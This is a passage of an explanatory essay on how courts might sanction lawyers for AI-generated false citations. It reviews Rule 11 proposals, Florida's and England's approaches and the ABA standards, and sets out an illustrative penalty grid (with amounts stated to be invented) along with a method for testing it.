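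Correcting only some errors can also backfire. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a federal case in Missouri that Charlotin lists, the insurer's lawyers corrected their two worst citations a week after submitting them. The judge acknowledged the prompt notice but pointed to other misquotations it had left out, and did not believe that typing errors or poor eyesight had caused them. The case ended with a $1,000 fine, an order to pay costs and one lawyer's withdrawal. Lawyers reading it might disagree about whether correcting every error or correcting none would have been safer. The judge later accepted a technical audit suggesting that people, not AI, had made the errors. Their source would have mattered less under a rule based only on whether a filing contained errors.

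Courts also find it harder to learn from AI errors when lawyers stay silent about them. In 466 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified," perhaps often because the lawyer never named it. Rule 11's 21-day withdrawal period lets a lawyer correct an error privately, with little penalty, once an opponent has found it, but nobody else learns what went wrong. A court could offer something similar to lawyers who find their own mistakes, and publish the type of error and the tool without the lawyer's name. Other lawyers would then hear about a failing product from its first users, without waiting for one of them to be sanctioned.

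## How can a scheme combine fixed penalties with judgment?

Most current reform proposals do not specify the penalty. A few describe how a judge should choose it, but they rarely include amounts. A scheme would combine fixed penalties with judgment if it set a published range and let judges depart from it for stated reasons.

### Rodriguez's draft of Rule 11

Rodriguez wants official guidance on the minimum "reasonable inquiry" required when a lawyer uses AI. The lawyer would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and review any AI-written argument for logic and merit. The lawyer could not delegate these checks to a colleague or a program. The draft amendment would also apply one objective test of reasonableness regardless of who raises the problem, which would end New York's bad-faith test.

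An opponent could ask for sanctions over nonexistent authorities without waiting 21 days, but would have to give a sworn description of the search for them. A judge could still count a prompt withdrawal in the lawyer's favour. Rodriguez writes in a note on this change that it also covers invented quotations, but the draft text refers only to "non-existent legal authorities." A lawyer who invents a quotation from a real case could argue that the waiting period still applies.

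These changes make the duty more certain, but the changes to money awards make the penalty less predictable. Rule 11 now requires that a sanction be "limited" to what is enough to deter. The draft replaces "limited" with "tailored" and lets judges award the opponent's fees even in proceedings the judges started themselves. Because fee awards vary far more than fines, lawyers would have less idea what a violation would cost them. Many judges may still welcome the wider power, since 55% of those who answered a 2005 survey said Rule 11 should both deter and compensate.

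The draft leaves one large gap because Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, which are requests about exchanging evidence before trial. The false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* were in two such motions, so the judge used her inherent power. She could do the same under Rodriguez's version, and a scale of penalties written into Rule 11 would not have bound her either.

### Florida's rule and the federal committee

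Several Florida circuit courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify the accuracy of their filings, which Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called a "patchwork." In *In re Amendments* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida replaced those orders with one statewide duty concerning legal authorities. Muñiz barred lower courts from adding their own disclosure or certification requirements, though they may still warn filers about sanctions. The penalty is not fixed, since the list of sanctions runs from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal and ends with "other sanctions."

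Florida's requirement that cited authorities exist is strict because of its position in the rule. A signer vouches "to the best of the signer's knowledge" that the document has good grounds, but that phrase does not qualify the promise that the authorities exist. On a literal reading, a careful lawyer misled by a database has broken the rule, and the judge decides only whether to punish.

Barksdale proposed the same words for federal Rule 11, but placed them after the rule's opening phrase about belief formed after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who inquired carefully would then comply, and judges would again have to decide what was reasonable. Federal drafters who wanted a rule as certain as Florida's would have to put the words in a separate sentence.

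Rule 11 is unlikely to change soon. The U.S. Courts website lists Barksdale's suggestion as 26-CV-21, and by November 2026 the numbering had reached 49. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), written three weeks before her suggestion arrived, brought forward six rule changes, none of them to Rule 11. The committee had put those six out for comment in August 2025, and on the usual schedule they would take effect in December 2027. A Rule 11 change put out for comment in August 2027 would therefore take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

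States are moving faster. New York is amending its rules to keep out "citations to fictitious legal authority," according to the NY Daily Record (2026). The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering whether to require filers to verify AI citations.

### What English judges do with false citations

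English judges have said which responses suit which kinds of fault. They did so after a barrister, Sarah Forey, cited nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. The first judge to hear the claim found five, which the lawyers had called "minor citation errors," according to the New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, the expense their conduct had caused the other side.

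In the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges then considered Forey's case alongside another involving false material. They listed the responses open to a court and explained when most of them are appropriate.

| Response | When the judges expect to use it |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | On its own, only in exceptional cases |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and this cost a party money |
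| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as deliberately deceiving the court |

The list also includes ordinary costs orders and striking out the case. The judges named seven factors for choosing among the responses, including how the false material reached the court, whether the lawyer explained it immediately and fully, and what it cost other people.

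English lawyers can predict that the likely minimum is a referral, and they know that carelessness alone is not contempt. They can't predict how much they might have to pay or what the regulator will do. The judges decided against contempt proceedings for both lawyers, according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). They also warned that future hearings would examine whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure that their lawyers knew their duties.

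### A test with four parts

Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, wrote the EDRM critique of *Johnson v. Dunn* and propose a test to replace that kind of ruling. A judge would score four things as high, medium or low and explain each score: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the lawyer's candour and efforts to put things right, and the need for deterrence. Low to medium scores would lead to a correction, training, an admonition or payment of fees. Medium to high scores would lead to a public reprimand, and high scores to removal from the case, suspension from that court or referral to the bar.

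The test is mainly meant to separate recklessness from an honest mistake. Two of the three Alabama lawyers did not know that their colleague had used ChatGPT, and their firm later reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Artigliere and Hamilton think their test might have led to lighter penalties that varied among the three. They contrast the ruling with *Lacey*, in which Michael Wilner made two law firms pay $31,000 but did not sanction or name any individual lawyer.

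The test would force judges to explain themselves, but two judges could still reach very different scores because it doesn't define "high" harm or weight the four parts. The scoring is also confusing. Penalties rise with the number of high scores, so a high score for candour must mean that the lawyer behaved badly. Artigliere and Hamilton do not score *Johnson v. Dunn*, so readers can't use it as a model.

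### Two older scales

American bar authorities have had a similar scale of penalties since 1986 in the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*. For false statements to a court, the penalty depends on what the lawyer knew and the harm done. Disbarment is generally appropriate for a lawyer who meant to deceive the court and caused serious harm, and suspension for one who knew the material was false. A negligent lawyer usually receives a reprimand, or an admonition if the lapse was isolated and did little damage. The disciplinary authority then adjusts the penalty for matters such as earlier offences, remorse and efforts to repair the damage.

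A lawyer who trusted a chatbot would usually be classed as negligent, which helps to explain why many US judges think a fine is enough. But grading penalties by fault has not clearly made them consistent. The law professor Leslie Levin argued in 1998 that lawyer discipline remained inconsistent, partly because authorities had so much discretion in applying the standards.

British universities have tried a more arithmetical scale. Peter Tennant and Gill Rowell published a points tariff for plagiarism in 2010, after an earlier survey had found large differences between universities' penalties. Students collect points for previous offences, the amount copied, their year of study, the weight of the assignment and any attempt at disguise. A first offence adds 100 points and a second 150. If a second-year student copies between a fifth and half of an ordinary essay, the total is

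$$100 + 130 + 115 + 30 = 375$$

This total falls in a band whose penalties range from a formal warning to a capped mark on a rewritten essay. A second offence would bring the total to 425, and the student would face at least the capped mark. Disguising the offence adds 40 points, and admitting it does not reduce the total.

The tariff is precise about the facts and sensibly leaves a choice of penalty within each band. Several universities borrowed or adapted it, which is evidence that institutions will use such a scale. However, nobody seems to have published a comparison of penalties before and after its adoption, so the tariff is not evidence that the scale works.

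### An illustrative grid

A court could build a simpler version for false citations. The amounts below are invented for illustration. The rows and columns reflect what judges already seem to care about. A review of cases from 2025 by the law firm Sterne Kessler found lighter penalties for lawyers who made few errors and for those who were honest about them.

| False items | Checked, but missed errors | Did not check | Had already received a warning |
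|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Warning | $500–$1,500 | $2,000–$5,000 |
| 3–9 | Warning to $1,000 | $1,500–$3,500 | $5,000–$10,000 |
| 10 or more | $1,000–$3,000 | $3,500–$8,000 | $10,000–$20,000 |

The judge would start by counting false items. Each nonexistent authority counts once, and so does each real authority that the filer misquotes or seriously misdescribes. An invented quotation from an invented case does not count separately, which settles a question Oregon's judges have disagreed on.

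The column depends first on how careful the filer was and then on how candid. A full admission before a judge asks moves the filer one column to the left, and a misleading explanation moves them one to the right. Someone who has already received a warning cannot move left, but an admission puts the penalty at the bottom of the range. People without lawyers pay a quarter of each amount. Judges can go outside the range if they give written reasons. They decide separately whether to award the opponent's costs, based on proof of what the false material cost.

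### Three cases in the grid

Suppose a tenant without a lawyer answers an eviction claim by citing four cases that a chatbot invented. The tenant checked none of them but admits this as soon as the landlord's lawyer writes. The admission moves the tenant from the "did not check" column to the first column, and the reduction for people without lawyers then sets the penalty between a warning and $250. Oregon has charged people in this position a flat $500.

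The grid would treat Keith Powell, who paid that $500 after an earlier admonition, much more harshly than the tenant, as it should. If he had three to nine false items, his range would be $1,250 to $2,500. But a judge could still fine him $500 and write that he could not afford more.

The brief in *Ringo* contained three false items that its lawyer never properly explained, so the judge could not know whether the lawyer had checked anything. The grid needs a default for such cases, and treating unexplained errors as unchecked gives lawyers a reason to explain them. With that default, the range is $1,500 to $3,500, which includes the actual fine of $2,000. This match is little evidence that the grid works, because its invented amounts drew on decisions like this one.

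Suppose a judge warns a lawyer in January about an invented case, and in June the lawyer files a brief with two more, then admits it before anyone asks. Under the grid, the penalty is $2,000, which is four times the minimum for an unchecked first offence of the same size and as much as the lawyer in *Ringo* paid for three errors. A judge who thought this too lenient could also refer the lawyer to the bar, as the English judges would probably have done the first time.

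### Where the grid helps and where it misleads

With the grid, lawyers would know roughly what the penalty for an error is before they file, and in many cases they would expect to pay less by admitting an error than by concealing it. Suppose an unchecked brief contains three to nine false items and there is a 10% chance of discovery. At the middle of the penalty ranges, a lawyer who admits the errors early pays $500. A lawyer who conceals them moves into the third column and pays $7,500 if caught, or $750 on average.

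With ten or more false items, concealment becomes cheaper than admission, at an average of $1,500 against $2,000. The grid would therefore fail to encourage honesty in the filings that most need correcting, unless the court raised the last range or lowered the penalty for admission. Lawyers who have already been warned gain little from an admission, because a scheme that punishes repetition firmly has less room to reward candour.

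The grid's dollar ranges allow a lot of disagreement. For the Indiana lawyer who filed nonexistent citations three times, a magistrate judge recommended $15,000 and the trial judge imposed $6,000, according to Sterne Kessler. The larger figure is 2.5 times the smaller. The top of each range is two to three times the bottom, so two judges could disagree almost as much as those two did and stay in the same cell. Narrower ranges would reduce such disagreement but produce more departures.

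Counting items also creates abrupt jumps in the penalty. A third false citation can triple the minimum fine, which is hard to justify if it was a minor case in a footnote. The count also depends on how many citations somebody checked. If a brief contains 12 false citations but a busy opponent finds only two, it falls in the top row.

The grid leaves out two important facts: whether the false material affected a ruling, as it did in the Georgia divorce case, and what role the lawyer played. The lawyer who signed the Alabama motions would get the same fine as the partner who added the false citations. Judges would have to depart from the range to reflect these facts. If they did so repeatedly for the same reason, that reason should become part of the grid.

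Lawyers may also think the numbers in a penalty grid are more scientific than they are. The federal sentencing guidelines drew on records of many past sentences, but a court writing a grid for AI misuse would have only a few hundred scattered rulings, and nobody knows which of those penalties worked.

### Testing the grid before relying on it

Kassin's method from the 1980s, in which many judges rule on the same file, would show whether the grid makes penalties more consistent. A researcher could write eight short files and have a group of judges decide four of them. A random half of the judges would then receive the grid, and all of them would decide the other four files. The judges without the grid are needed for comparison because opinions may converge anyway as AI cases become familiar. Half of each group should see the two sets of files in reverse order, in case one set is harder.

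Suppose that, in one case file, half the judges would fine the filer without the grid and 80% would with it. Two judges picked at random would disagree 50% of the time without the grid and 32% with it. A researcher would need about 40 judges in each group to detect that difference reliably from a single file. That is more than Kassin had for any of his disputes, so a court system would need to recruit widely or pool the results of several files.

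Judges can agree on a bad penalty, so at least one file should describe someone whom the grid would treat unfairly, such as a lawyer who relied on a trusted colleague, as in *Cohen*. If every judge with the grid imposed the listed fine, the ranges would be replacing judgment instead of guiding it. A preprint server could run the same test on its moderators, using ban lengths instead of fines.

The grid would then have to be tested on real cases. Rule 11 already requires judges to explain any sanction they order, but not a decision to impose none. Under the grid, courts would publish every outcome, including warnings (without names) and decisions to do nothing. Each entry would give the number of false items, the grid column, the amount and any reason for departing from the grid. Courts would also check a random sample of filings each year to see whether errors had become rarer.

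A small court with twenty cases a year would have only about two for each of the grid's nine cells and would learn slowly, so several courts would have to share one grid and combine their records. They could review it after a year and let it expire after two unless they renewed it. Frequent departures in one column would suggest that its ranges are wrong, and the judges' written reasons would help to show why. The courts should also check whether most errors still involve nonexistent cases. If misdescribed rulings had become the larger problem, counting them as single items might no longer make sense, since judges often disagree about whether a summary is false.
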